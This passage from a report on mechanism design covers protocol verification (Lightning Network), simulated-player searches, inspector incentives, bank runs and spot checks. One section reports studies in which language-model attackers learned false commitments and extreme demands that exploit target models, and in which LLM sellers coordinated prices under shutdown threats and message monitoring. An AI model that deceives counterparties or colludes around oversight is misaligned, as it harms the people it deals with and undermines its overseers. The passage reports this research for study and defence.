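- **Weak immunity.** A player who sticks to the honest strategy never ends up with a loss, whatever the others do. In symbols, there is an honest strategy combination σ such that u_p(σ_p, τ_−p) ≥ 0 for every player p and every behaviour τ of the others.
- **Collusion resilience.** No group S that leaves out at least one player can deviate and earn more in total than it would on the honest path, provided the remaining players respond suitably.
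- **Practicality.** The honest path is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so selfish players would follow it.

The first property protects honest players from harm, and the other two remove the gain from cheating. A variant called weaker immunity tolerates infinitesimal losses. The defending strategy may differ between properties, because players can choose their defence to suit the attack.

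CheckMate turns each property into a formula and passes it to Z3, a program that decides whether formulas can be true. If the answer depends on something unknown, such as whether a is larger than a fee f, CheckMate splits the problem into cases. When a property fails, CheckMate can also return an attack and the weakest extra condition on the payoffs that would make the property hold.

### A small protocol with a bad branch

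The Lightning Network lets two people pay each other in bitcoin without recording every payment on the blockchain. Alice and Bob lock money in a joint account, called a channel, and exchange signed statements of its current balance. Either can close the channel by publishing the latest statement. Alice could also publish an old statement that gives her more. To deter this, the protocol makes her wait for her money, and in the meantime Bob can prove the fraud and take her entire balance. He has to pay a transaction fee to do so.

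*Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2021) models this closing phase in detail, and Brugger and colleagues give a simplified version. In the table, a and b are the two balances, d is the amount Alice tries to steal and f is the fee. α is the benefit of closing the channel and ε is the cost of waiting, and both are infinitesimal.

| Alice's move | Bob's reply | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
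|---|---|---|---|
| Closes alone, honestly | (none) | α − ε | α |
| Proposes closing together | Ignores it | −a | −b |
| Proposes closing together | Signs | α | α |
| Publishes an old statement | Ignores it | d + α − ε | −d + α |
| Publishes an old statement | Proves the fraud | −a | a − f + α |

If the honest path is closing alone, weak immunity requires Bob to have a safe reply to everything Alice might do. If she proposes closing together, he can sign. If she publishes an old statement, ignoring it costs him d, so the only reply that can be safe is to prove the fraud. That gives him a − f, which is a loss if Alice's balance a is smaller than the fee f. Weak immunity therefore requires a ≥ f, and also α ≥ ε so that Alice doesn't lose by waiting.

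Cheating can also be profitable. Suppose Alice has 1 left in the channel, the fee is 3 and she publishes a false statement that takes 1 from Bob. Proving the fraud would cost Bob 2 overall and ignoring it costs him 1, so he ignores it and Alice keeps the money. The punishment deters theft only if the cheat has enough money left in the channel.

Now suppose a is at least f. Closing alone passes the collusion test, because Bob can threaten to ignore any proposal to close together. It still fails the practicality test, because a selfish Bob would sign instead, and Alice would save the infinitesimal cost of waiting. This failure is harmless because it leads to another honest ending. In the full model of the protocol, closing together passes all three tests.

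Collusion causes more damage in Lightning's routing phase. Alice can pay Bob through three intermediaries who each earn a fee f. She promises m + 3f to the first intermediary, who promises m + 2f to the next, and so on until the last one promises m to Bob. Each recipient can collect by presenting a secret that Bob initially holds. Bob reveals the secret to collect his money, and normally it then passes back along the chain so that each intermediary can collect in turn. In the wormhole attack, the last intermediary passes the secret straight to the first, who uses it to collect from Alice. The middle one ties up money without earning a fee, and the two attackers share 3f instead of 2f.

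Researchers had proved such protocols secure by the standards of cryptography. As Rain and colleagues explain, those proofs have to allow for every possible behaviour and don't examine whether participants gain from it, so they can miss a profitable attack that CheckMate's collusion test finds. For a larger model of the same phase, *Scaling CheckMate* found that no restriction on the amounts would make the protocol resistant to collusion, so its structure has to change.

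### How far the tree method scales

*Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* reports run times for 15 models on a desktop processor, in most cases for all the security properties together. Seven of the models are textbook puzzles, which share one row in the table.

| Model | Nodes in the tree | Players | 2023 version (seconds) | 2024 version (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven textbook games | 5 to 52 | 2 to 4 | 0.18 to 27.08 | 0.02 to 1.07 |
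| Lightning closing, simplified | 8 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Lightning routing, simplified | 17 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Auction | 92 | 4 | 1.72 | 0.11 |
| Lightning closing, full | 221 | 2 | 9.60 | 0.34 |
| Lightning routing, three players | 21,688 | 3 | 242.54 | 6.83 |
| Lightning unlocking | 36,113 | 5 | 478.58 | 10.85 |
| Tic-tac-toe without redundant branches | 58,748 | 2 | 254.87 | 107.84 |
| Tic-tac-toe, all branches | 549,946 | 2 | over an hour | over an hour |

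The developers included the full game of tic-tac-toe to show the tool's limits. The auction model failed the collusion test because the auctioneer and one bidder can arrange for that bidder to win.

*Divide and Conquer* (Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) extended the tool to analyse the branches of a tree separately and then combine the results. For each branch, the new method records for which players it is weak immune, against which groups it resists collusion, and which payoffs selfish players could reach. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" for each branch is not enough. In the closing protocol, for example, the branch in which Alice proposes closing together is unsafe for her because Bob might ignore her, but that doesn't make closing alone unsafe, since she can avoid the branch.

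The new version often does less work. It examined 16 of the three-player routing model's 21,688 nodes to show that the model isn't weak immune, which took 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.98 for the old method. But one practicality test on the closing model took longer, 2.1 seconds instead of 0.3. Analysts can change one branch of a model without repeating the whole analysis. Bocevska and colleagues verified a four-player routing model with more than 100 million nodes by building and checking it piece by piece.

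If a protocol passes all three tests, the proof holds for every permitted value of the symbols. But practicality requires only that one subgame-perfect equilibrium lead to the honest path. Another subgame-perfect equilibrium can exist if some player is indifferent between two endings, and Nash equilibria that rely on empty threats can remain regardless. CheckMate also can't represent the factory's pay rule directly, because the inspectors report without seeing each other's reports.

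The collusion test doesn't cover agreements among all the players. If a model's only players were the two inspectors, the test would miss an agreement between them to stop checking, so the analyst should make the factory a player too. Outsiders with a stake, such as miners who might take a bribe, should also be players. Avarikioti and colleagues add that passing an incentive test doesn't make a protocol good, since one that destroys half of everybody's funds can pass theirs as long as nobody gains by deviating.

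### Searching with simulated players

Some mechanisms have too many moves, too much hidden information or too much chance for these tools. Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses a simulator instead of a full payoff table. The analyst chooses a few strategies, simulates each combination, averages the payoffs into a small table and solves the resulting game. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) notes that the estimates come from noisy or sparse data, so the table can differ from the true game. The first published study of this type, by Walsh and colleagues in 2002, examined pricing games and auctions with up to 20 players and a few handwritten strategies.

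Newer methods generate strategies automatically. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes the best-known framework, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO solves the current small table and uses the solution to select which opponents to train against. A learning algorithm then trains a better response against those opponents, and PSRO adds it to the table. These steps repeat until learning produces nothing better.

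The usual measure of success is regret. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) defines a player's regret as the most that player could gain by changing strategy alone. When every player's regret is zero, the players are in equilibrium. In practice the analyst can only estimate regret against the strategies found so far, so a low estimate may mean that the learner overlooked a better strategy.

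Even a perfect learner can miss harmful equilibria. Suppose an analyst starts PSRO with two honest inspectors. The best response to an honest colleague is to be honest, so the search stops at once with zero regret. This confirms the intended equilibrium but doesn't reveal any others. If the analyst starts with two inspectors who always say "fine", the search also stops at once, but at a harmful equilibrium. The analyst therefore has to run the search from many starting points, including deliberately bad ones.

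*SquirRL* (Hou, 2019) used deep reinforcement learning to search for attacks on blockchain reward rules. The learner first rediscovered known attacks, including the best strategy for selfish mining, in which a miner hides newly found blocks so that others waste their work. It then found a new attack on a simplified version of the mechanism that makes Ethereum's blocks final. The attack raises the attacker's rewards by up to 30%. *SquirRL* also showed that the selfish-mining strategy stops being an equilibrium when several miners use it. The results suggested that no profitable equilibrium exists with more than two competing selfish miners, but Hou notes that they don't prove this.

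Finding an attack is stronger evidence than failing to find one, because anyone can replay the attack's moves and check from the payments whether it worked. A failed search shows only that one learner, with its particular set of moves and training time, found nothing. If 100 independent runs find no attack, an analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that this search would succeed in fewer than about 3% of runs. An attack that the learner cannot represent could still exist.

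According to *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* (2025), a deep learning study estimated that one strategic mining attack becomes profitable when the attacker holds about 24.2% of the staked coins. This figure is an upper limit on the true safety threshold, because a better attack could be profitable with a smaller share.

### Language models rewarded for profit

A search can also use language models as players, which lets it cover negotiation and persuasion. In *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), one model attacks another in simple economic games, with its own profit as the only feedback. The search varies the attacker's instructions, plays each version against the target several times, keeps the most profitable ones and repeats. It uses no list of attacks or labeled conversations.

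In one game, two players negotiate over how to split 100, and each has private costs of 30. An even split leaves each with 20, and if they fail to agree, both get nothing. The players can gain at most 40 between them, so the target can earn at most 40 minus the attacker's profit. Wang and colleagues tested each attacker in 20 games before and after the search.

| Target model | Attacker's average profit before | Attacker's average profit after | Most the target can have averaged after |
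|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | 0.9 |

All six targets had looked equally capable before the search, but five of them lost money on average, even though they could have refused any deal. The attackers learned to probe for information, open with extreme demands and make false commitments. Wang and colleagues wrote short rules based on the successful attacks and added them to the targets' instructions, which made most of those attacks fail. An analyst would have to run the search again to learn whether the new instructions also stop other attacks.

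These results show a weakness in the players more than in the rules, because a target could avoid any loss by walking away. The targets also couldn't adapt, so the outcomes are not equilibria. Still, the results show that a mechanism that is safe for careful participants can cause losses for the participants it actually has.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested for collusion in a market where five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds. Sellers valued each lot at $80 and buyers at $100, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, sellers could message one another. An "urgent" note from a chief executive threatened to shut them down if their profit margins were poor. Under oversight, another model read their messages and could restrict them to five characters.

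| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and urgency | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | 96.16 | 450 |

Sellers who could exchange messages coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but they didn't earn more. With 10 sessions in each condition, the ranges of uncertainty overlap for both price and profit. Five sellers who each sold one lot in every round at $90 would have made 1,500, so the sellers evidently lost many sales by asking for high prices. A seller could probably do better by undercutting the others, which suggests that the high prices aren't a stable equilibrium. The clearest result is that pressure to make money raised prices to about $96, and that oversight then made almost no difference.

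### Whether simulated players resemble real ones

Simulated players may not behave like the people or firms who will use the mechanism, and research on markets gives this objection considerable support. In 1962 Vernon Smith showed that small groups of people trading in a double auction quickly approach the competitive price, even though each knows only what the good is worth to them. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with three newer language models. In the fifth round, the spread of prices around the competitive level was 3.5% in Smith's human market and between 11.7% and 28.1% in the simulated ones. The smallest model came closest to the human result.

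This affects how to read the collusion study, in which Agrawal and colleagues treat tiny price cuts, such as one cent, as a possible signal between sellers. Struski and colleagues saw traders make one-cent changes round after round without closing a deal, in a market where nobody could send messages. They conclude that prices above the competitive level are weaker evidence of collusion among language models than economists would normally assume.

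The choice of simulated player can reverse a finding. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two sellers of identical goods. Buyers all go to the cheaper seller, and the equilibrium price is close to cost. The study paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 markets had reached competitive prices, but when two copies of one algorithm, UCB, played each other, prices stayed near the maximum. Algorithms that observed only their own profits often needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle, so a shorter simulation could have shown high prices that later disappeared.

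Language models gave both results, depending on how the researchers deployed them. Models kept prices high when they received the raw record of recent periods, including the rival's prices, and set one price every period. They moved towards competition when they received summaries and revised a range of likely prices every 25 periods. A test of one arrangement is therefore weak evidence about the other, even when the underlying model is the same.

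A simulation that finds an attack is stronger evidence than one that finds no problem. If a simulated player finds a sequence of moves that takes money from an honest participant, the rules allow real participants to make the same moves. If the simulation finds a bad equilibrium, the analyst can confirm it by checking that no player gains by changing strategy alone. But the simulation is weak evidence of whether real participants would find the attack or settle on the equilibrium, unless the simulated players resemble them. When a simulation finds no problem, that result depends entirely on which players were simulated. Analysts should therefore vary the players' learning methods, information and starting behaviour, as well as the length of the runs, and publish the combinations they tried.

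## Rating a harmful equilibrium by damage and likelihood

When the two inspectors have four strategies each, there are 11 equilibria, ten of which harm the factory. A reviewer can rank these ten by urgency, based on how much the designer loses if the players settle on each one and how likely they are to do so.

### Measuring the damage

The reviewer measures damage by estimating how much the mechanism's mistakes cost. Suppose the factory scraps any item that either inspector calls faulty and ships the rest. Shipping a faulty item costs the factory 100, and scrapping a good one costs 30. If both inspectors always say "fine", the factory ships everything, including the 20% of items that are faulty, and loses 20 per item on average. If both always say "faulty", it scraps everything, including the 80% that are good, and loses 24. If both reverse their reports, it ships the faulty items, scraps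 the good ones and loses 44. The inspectors' pay comes to 20 per item in all these cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Researchers often express damage as a ratio. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) defines the price of anarchy as the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that any behaviour could produce. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

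In the inspector example, the total cost is the cost of checking plus the cost of mistakes. Pay is not counted because it only moves money from the factory to the inspectors. In the cheapest arrangement, one inspector checks and the other says "fine" about everything, which costs 1 per item. This is not an equilibrium, because the one who checks would rather stop. The best equilibrium is honest inspection, which costs 2, so the price of stability is 2/1 = 2. The worst is reversed reporting, which costs 44 for mistakes plus 2 for checking, so the price of anarchy is 46/1 = 46.

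The worst equilibrium can cost far more than the best one in ordinary systems too. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues) studies networks in which the users of each link split its cost equally. Suppose 100 users can connect through a link that costs 1 or a link that costs 100. If all of them use the expensive link, each pays 1 and would still pay 1 after moving alone to the cheap link. This is therefore an equilibrium, and it costs 100 times the optimum. But every network of this type with k users also has an equilibrium that costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times the optimum, which is about 5.2 times for 100 users.

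Anshelevich and colleagues recommend the price of stability when a protocol proposes a solution that each user can accept or leave, and the price of anarchy when almost nothing coordinates the users. The factory proposes a solution by telling its inspectors to check, but it can't count on them to comply because they would both earn more in another equilibrium. The worst case is therefore the right measure for the factory. It is also the right measure when a single failure would be irreparable.

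Neither ratio measures how firmly players hold to an equilibrium. In *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) study a fixed number of drivers on roads that get slower as traffic grows. They prove that when a game reaches the highest possible price of anarchy, every driver is indifferent between their current route and their route in the optimum, so a tiny incentive would dislodge the equilibrium. The inspectors' bad equilibria are much sturdier, because an inspector who starts checking honestly loses 3 if the colleague always says "fine" and 10 if the colleague reverses every report.

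### Higher pay and lower risk

A simple test of likelihood is to treat one equilibrium as more likely than another if it pays every player more. The test assumes that players can recognise the better equilibrium and trust one another to aim for it, which is easier if they can talk. Both inspectors earn 10 when they always say "fine" and 9 when they are honest, so by this test always saying "fine" is more likely than honesty. Always saying "faulty" also pays 10, so the test can't rank it against always saying "fine".

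Risk dominance assumes that a player has no idea what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two strategies, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. In the stag hunt, the standard example, two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt a stag, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and a hare hunter always earns 2. Both hunters earn more if they hunt the stag together, but a stag hunter with an unpredictable partner earns only 1.5 on average, so hunting hares is risk dominant.

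For the inspectors, the two tests give the same result: "always fine" both pays more than honesty and is safer. If the colleague is either honest or always says "fine", honesty is the better choice only when the chance of an honest colleague is above 3/4, the break-even point found earlier. An inspector who thinks the two are equally likely expects 8 from honesty and 9 from "fine". Honesty is also worse than "always faulty" unless the colleague is honest with probability above 9/16.

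Always saying "fine" and always saying "faulty" tie when compared only with each other, but "fine" does better if an inspector thinks the colleague might also be honest. If the colleague is equally likely to be honest, always say "fine" or always say "faulty", then "fine" pays 6 on average, honesty 5.67 and "faulty" 4.

### Critical mass

Most mechanisms have more than two participants, so a reviewer needs to know how many of them it takes to establish an equilibrium. Kalai and Kalai (2023), in *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, define the critical mass of an equilibrium as the smallest number m such that whenever at least m players follow the equilibrium, each of them is making a best response, whatever the remaining players do. Dominant strategies have a critical mass of 1, and every Nash equilibrium has a critical mass of at most n, the number of players. An equilibrium's resilience is n minus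 its critical mass. This is the number of players who can defect without giving anyone else a reason to defect too.

In one of their examples, 12 passengers each choose between a private taxi for $100 and a shared van that costs $180 in total. Everyone taking a taxi is an equilibrium, because a lone van passenger would pay $180. Everyone taking the van is also an equilibrium, with a critical mass of only 2, because two people in the van pay at most $90 each. If one passenger commits to the van, it becomes the best choice for the other 11, so a single departure is enough to end the taxi equilibrium. If the van cost $1,000, its critical mass would rise to 10.

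With two inspectors, every equilibrium in the table has a critical mass of 2, so the measure can't rank them. Suppose instead that the factory has ten inspectors and draws two at random for each item. Honest inspection then has a critical mass of 8, because an inspector needs at least three quarters of the other nine to be honest, which means seven. "Always fine" has a critical mass of 6, or 4 if honesty is the only alternative anyone considers. So three inspectors who stop checking can unravel honest inspection, while it takes at least seven honest inspectors to unravel "always fine" when everyone else keeps to it.

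Critical mass depends only on which strategy is best, not on how much better it is. Kalai and Kalai point out that it treats a player who risks a tiny loss for an enormous gain the same as one who does the reverse. A reviewer should therefore use it alongside risk dominance, which accounts for the size of payoffs.

### Where learning players end up

Participants who use a mechanism repeatedly can adjust as they go. Replicator dynamics is a simple model of this, borrowed from evolutionary biology. If a share x of the population uses a strategy, that share changes at the rate

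x × (the strategy's payoff − the average payoff),

so strategies that do better than average spread. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the population ends up there. If every starting point is equally likely, the size of the basin is the probability of reaching the equilibrium.

*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) calculates that two learning players in a stag hunt reach the risk-dominant equilibrium from 73.6% of starting points. By the same method, two inspectors who can only choose between honesty and "always fine" reach honesty from 16% of starting points and "always fine" from 84%. If many inspectors learn as one population instead, they converge on honesty when more than three quarters of them start out honest, which is 25% of starting points. "Always fine" is the more likely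 outcome in both cases, but its probability depends on the learning model.

Panageas and Piliouras also combine likelihood with damage. Their average price of anarchy weights the damage from each equilibrium by the size of its basin. In one family of coordination games, the ordinary price of anarchy grows without limit as a payoff increases, but the average one stays between 1.15 and 1.21 because few starting points lead to the bad equilibrium. In the factory, 84% of starting points lead to the bad equilibrium, so the average loss is 0.84 × 20, or about 16.8 per item.

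Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, applied this test to students who grade each other's work. They used 325,523 assessments from 17 online courses to estimate how graders' impressions were related on each of 104 questions. For each question and payment rule, they simulated learning from 100 random starting points and counted how often the population became truthful. Under the factory's rule and the original form of peer prediction, the truthful basin was often small. In one simple example, the population could end up always giving the same report even when more than half of it started out truthful.

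Rules that compare reports across several tasks did much better. The most promising, Correlated Agreement, rewards two graders for agreeing about the same piece of work and subtracts a penalty for agreeing about different ones, so constant reports earn nothing. Another rule removes the equilibria in which everyone gives the same report, but the simulated population still ended up very close to them, which an analyst who checked only the list of equilibria would have missed.

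In these simulations, Shnayder and colleagues estimated the graders' impressions from their actual reports, which may not have been honest. They also left out reversed reporting, assumed that the tasks never change, and ignored chance effects in small groups.

Which equilibrium players reach also depends on how they learn. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two players with "no regret", meaning that in the long run neither would have earned noticeably more by sticking to a single strategy. It proves that no regret alone can't guarantee truthful reports under any peer prediction mechanism that looks back a fixed number of rounds, because the players could settle on uninformative reports without regret. It also proves that, for a family of learning rules that follow past rewards closely enough, players under Correlated Agreement with two possible observations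 converge either to truthful reports or to both reversing their reports. The paper counts both outcomes as success, but the second is the factory's most expensive equilibrium.

The inspectors' mixed equilibria are less worrying if the players learn, because a small disturbance sends learning players away from them. This reasoning doesn't apply to the rollups described earlier, where the only equilibria are mixed, so players have no stable alternative to move to.

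### Bank runs

All these tests rank equilibria, but a designer setting a payment or deposit would like to know a probability. Economists have calculated a probability for bank runs. Banks let depositors withdraw at any time but invest the money for long periods. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this arrangement has both a good equilibrium and a bad one.

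Suppose 100 depositors each put 1 into a bank, which invests it all. The investment returns 1 per unit if the bank ends it after one year and 2 per unit if the bank waits two years. Twenty depositors will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank offers 1.25 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and the others share whatever is left after two years. This insures depositors against needing their money early.

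If only those 20 withdraw, the bank pays out 25 and the remaining 75 grows to 150. The 80 patient depositors get 1.875 each, more than the 1.25 they could have taken early, so waiting is an equilibrium. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after 80 customers. A patient depositor who waits then gets nothing, while one who joins the queue has an 80% chance of 1.25, so a run is an equilibrium too. With n early withdrawals, waiting pays

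2(100 − 1.25n)/(100 − n),

which falls below 1.25 once n exceeds 60. In a run, depositors get 1 on average, which is no more than the worst they could have done by investing on their own.

Diamond and Dybvig found that a run is possible whenever the early payment is above 1, the amount the bank can raise by ending the investment early. A payment of 1 would prevent runs but provide no insurance. In their model, anything that makes people expect a run can start one, including a bad earnings report or a run on another bank. The model therefore doesn't determine how likely a run is.

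### Turning the run into a probability

*Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) closed this gap by giving depositors slightly different information. In a version of the example, the investment pays 4 after two years with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The probability θ measures the state of the economy and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average return is still 2. Each depositor sees θ with a small private error.

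If θ is below 1/3, a patient depositor should withdraw even if all the other patient depositors wait. Goldstein and Pauzner also assume that when θ is extremely high, the investment pays off early, so waiting is best whatever the others do. A depositor whose estimate of θ is just above 1/3 knows that others may have estimates below 1/3 and will withdraw, which is a reason to withdraw too. A depositor with a slightly higher estimate has the same worry about that depositor, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from the extremely high values, where depositors wait. Only one cut-off is consistent with both, and patient depositors withdraw if their estimate is below it and wait if it is above.

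At the cut-off, a depositor is indifferent, and considers every level of withdrawals between 20% and 100% equally likely. If depositors care only about their average payment, the cut-off for an early payment r is

θ* = (1 − 0.2r + ln r) / (4[1 − 0.2r − (r − 1) ln(0.8r/(r − 1))]).

When the private errors are tiny, θ* is also the probability of a run, because θ is equally likely to take any value. A run counts as a panic in the table if patient depositors would have waited had they expected the others to wait.

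| Early payment | Probability of any run | Probability of a panic run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25% | 0% |
| 1.10 | 39% | 11% |
| 1.25 | 60% | 27% |

The runs in the first row do no harm, because when θ is below 1/4 the investment is worth less than the 1 the bank gets by ending it. As the bank offers more insurance, runs become more likely and start to destroy investments worth keeping. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that the cut-off always rises with the early payment. The depositors in their model want insurance because they dislike risk. The table leaves out this dislike of risk to keep the arithmetic simple.

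Under their assumptions, banks should still offer some insurance, but less than they would if runs never happened. Elamin disputes part of this in *On the Non-Optimality of a Diamond-Dybvig Contract in the Goldstein-Pauzner Environment*, finding that this type of contract is optimal only under a condition on how much depositors fear ending up with nothing, and that the best contract might not be prone to runs.

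The proof of a single equilibrium also assumes that the economy can be good enough to make waiting best for everyone. Without that assumption, several equilibria remain. The usual argument for such games requires the incentive to withdraw to grow with every extra withdrawal, but here it peaks when the bank has just run out of money. Goldstein and Pauzner therefore needed a new proof, which assumes that the private errors are uniformly distributed.

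A reviewer can't apply the method to the factory as it stands, because no condition makes checking the best choice whatever the colleague does. Even if checking were free, an inspector whose colleague always says "fine" would earn 8 by checking and 10 by copying.

### Deposit insurance and risk-taking

Diamond and Dybvig show that a government guarantee can remove the bad equilibrium. If the government promises to make up any shortfall and can raise the money through taxes, a patient depositor does better by waiting, whatever the others do. If the number of people who need their money early is known, the government never has to pay, because the promise prevents the run. In the example, a bank could also prevent the run by refusing withdrawals after a set number between 20 and 60. But if the number of people who need their money early varies, this rule would sometimes turn some of them away.

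The guarantee can also encourage a bank to take risks, which the basic model leaves out because its investments carry no risk. Suppose a bank with shareholders owes insured depositors 100. It can make safe loans that will pay 110, or a gamble that pays 150 half the time and otherwise nothing. The shareholders keep 10 from the safe loans. The gamble gives them 50 half the time, or 25 on average, so they prefer it even though it returns only 75 on average. The insurer pays 100 whenever the gamble fails, so insured depositors have no reason to withdraw or demand more interest, as uninsured ones would. Diamond and Dybvig expected that deposit insurance would still be worthwhile but would need to come with bank regulation. A reviewer who relies on a guarantee to remove a harmful equilibrium should therefore add the risk-taking it encourages to the list of dangers.

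### When people don't play equilibria

One could object to all these ratings because people often don't play equilibria. In the beauty contest game, for example, each player chooses a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose the lowest number, but laboratory players often choose higher ones. By the end of the Halloween experiment on peer prediction, about half the groups under the first payment rule had settled on neither the honest equilibrium nor an uninformative one.

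The evidence suggests that testing how likely the equilibria are is more useful than only listing them. Kalai and Kalai attribute the beauty contest result to the equilibrium's lack of resilience, since one player's deviation gives the others a reason to deviate too. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Kim, Min and Wooders on stag hunts with more than two players. Fewer people joined the hunt as the number of hunters needed rose, although everyone hunting was always an equilibrium. Evidence from peer prediction is less consistent. Shnayder and colleagues mention an experiment in which workers didn't settle on useless reports, possibly because having many reports to choose from made it harder to coordinate.

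The objection does affect how a reviewer should measure damage, because players who fail to reach an equilibrium can still do harm. If one inspector is honest and the other reverses every report, they always disagree, so the factory scraps everything and loses 24 per item. Before relying on the ratings, a reviewer should also calculate the damage from combinations of strategies like this one, and should give likelihoods as broad bands rather than exact percentages.

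### A risk table for the inspectors

In the table, the factory has ten inspectors and picks two at random for each item. Half the items come from each shift, and the table includes the earlier equilibrium where inspectors call day-shift items "fine" and night-shift items "faulty". The likelihoods are judgements based on the tests above, assuming that nobody is paying the inspectors to reach a particular equilibrium.

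| Equilibrium | Factory's loss per item | Pay after costs | Critical mass | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (intended) | 0 | 9 | 8 | Low without other incentives, because "fine" pays more and is safer |
| Always "fine" | 20 | 10 | 6 | High: best paid, and safest against an unknown colleague |
| Always "faulty" | 24 | 10 | 6 | Low: riskier than "fine", and the factory would soon notice that it was scrapping everything |
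| Report by shift | 22 | 10 | 6 | Low: inspectors would need to share an arbitrary convention |
| Reversed reports | 44 | 9 | 8 | Very low, unless an ambiguous form leads inspectors to make the same mistake |
| Mixed strategies | 1 to 39 | 5 to 8.5 | 10 | Very low: any small disturbance upsets them |

"Always fine" should come first, although reversed reporting does more than twice the damage. Reversed reporting would deserve priority only if it were at least 45% as likely as "always fine". That threshold depends heavily on the cost of each mistake. If scrapping a good item cost 1,000 instead of 30, reversed reporting would lose the factory 820 per item, while "always fine" would still lose it 20. Reversed reporting would then come first even if it were a fortieth as likely.

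## Changing the rules so that the harmful equilibrium disappears

The most urgent harmful equilibrium for the inspectors is the one where both always say "fine". The factory could try to make it less likely, but changing the rules to remove it would be safer. The strongest rule changes make honesty each player's best choice whatever the others do, while weaker ones rely on players predicting one another correctly. Sometimes a designer can remove the gain from cheating, as pRFT does by raising the number of signatures a block needs. Otherwise the designer has to change what players earn, which requires information, money or trust in the players' reasoning.

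### Spot checks

In a spot check, the designer compares a report with the truth. Suppose the factory examines each item itself with probability s, and the inspectors don't know in advance which items it will choose. For the items it examines, the factory pays 10 for a true report and nothing for a false one. For all other items it pays for agreement, as before.

If the colleague always says "fine", checking now yields 7 + 2s on average and saying "fine" yields 10 − 2s, so checking is better once s exceeds 3/4. The other harmful equilibria disappear at smaller values of s.

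| Equilibrium | Pay in it | Best alternative for one inspector | Disappears when s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reports | 9 − 10s | Always say "faulty": 8 − 6s | 1/4 |
| Report by shift | 10 − 5s | Check night-shift items only: 5.5 + 3s | 9/16 |
| Always "faulty" | 10 − 8s | Check: 1 + 8s | 9/16 |
| Always "fine" | 10 − 2s | Check: 7 + 2s | 3/4 |

Above 3/4, checking and reporting truthfully pays strictly more than any other strategy, whatever the colleague does, so no other equilibrium can exist, not even a mixed one. A harmful equilibrium can survive if lying is sometimes just as good as honesty, as happened in the bridge example. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about voting schemes that choose the median proposal.

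If a factory has to examine three quarters of its items, inspectors save it little work. It can examine fewer if it drops the agreement payment and pays a fixed 10 for each report on an item it doesn't examine. An inspector who checks then earns 9 after the cost of checking, and one who always reports "fine" earns 10 − 2s on average, so checking is better once s exceeds 1/2. The agreement payment made more examinations necessary because it rewarded inspectors for matching a colleague who always reports "fine". With such a colleague, checking gains an average of 2 on items the factory examines but loses 2 on the others, and it also costs 1. Fixed pay removes the loss on the items the factory doesn't examine.

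The factory can reduce the examinations further by paying more for a true report on an examined item. If that payment is R, checking is worthwhile when 0.2 × R × s exceeds 1, that is, when s exceeds 5/R. With R = 50, the factory has to examine just over 10% of items, and with R = 100, just over 5%. If it pays nothing for unexamined reports, an inspector's average pay is slightly more than 5 per item in every case. The factory also no longer needs a second inspector to compare reports with, so its wage bill falls from 20 per item to about 5. However, the inspector's income now depends on which items are examined, and anyone who dislikes risk would want extra pay. The method also fails if the designer can't find out the truth about any item at any price.

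### Whether peer payments make things worse

The inspectors' numbers are an example of a more general result. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies people who evaluate things, such as students grading one another's essays. Each student can make the effort to read an essay carefully, or can check without effort something that reveals nothing about its quality, such as its length. All students who check the length see the same thing, just as all the inspectors see the same shift label. The teacher can have an assistant grade some of the essays.

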